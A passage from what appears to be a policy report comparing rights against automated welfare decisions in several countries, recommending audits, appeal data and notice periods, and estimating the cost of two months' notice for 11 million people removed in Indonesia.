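| Nigeria | To human involvement in a fully automated decision, and to contest it | Doesn't help people who were never on the register |
| Indonesia | To object to a fully automated decision | No data protection authority to enforce it |
| India | No specific right in the data law; the food security law provides complaints officers | People who get no notice may not know to complain |

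Most of these rights apply only when a decision is fully automated. A government can avoid them by having an official approve the result, even if the official checks nothing. In Indonesia, a minister signed the decree that removed 11 million people, and nobody could have reviewed each case. A better law would cover any decision that software heavily influenced.

None of the five countries appears to require its government to measure exclusion errors before launching such a system, or to hear appeals in a claimant's own language. Kenya's AI bill would require a risk assessment for AI in public administration, though SHA might argue that a linear regression isn't AI. The duty should depend on what a system decides, however simple its mathematics. Kenya's regulations already require SHA to comply with the data protection law and make special arrangements to register marginalised communities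 (Government of Kenya, 2024). They could also require it to publish how many appeals succeed, by county and language.

Governments could also check a random sample of refusals every month, as Brazil's auditors have shown is possible. Most importantly, they should keep paying existing recipients until they have told them about the decision and given them time to object. Indonesia offered a transition period only after it had removed people. Its government pays about 42,000 rupiah a month for each subsidised member, so two months' notice for all 11 million would have cost at most:

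11 million × 42,000 × 2 = 924 billion rupiah

That is somewhat more than $50 million, or about $5 for each person who lost cover.
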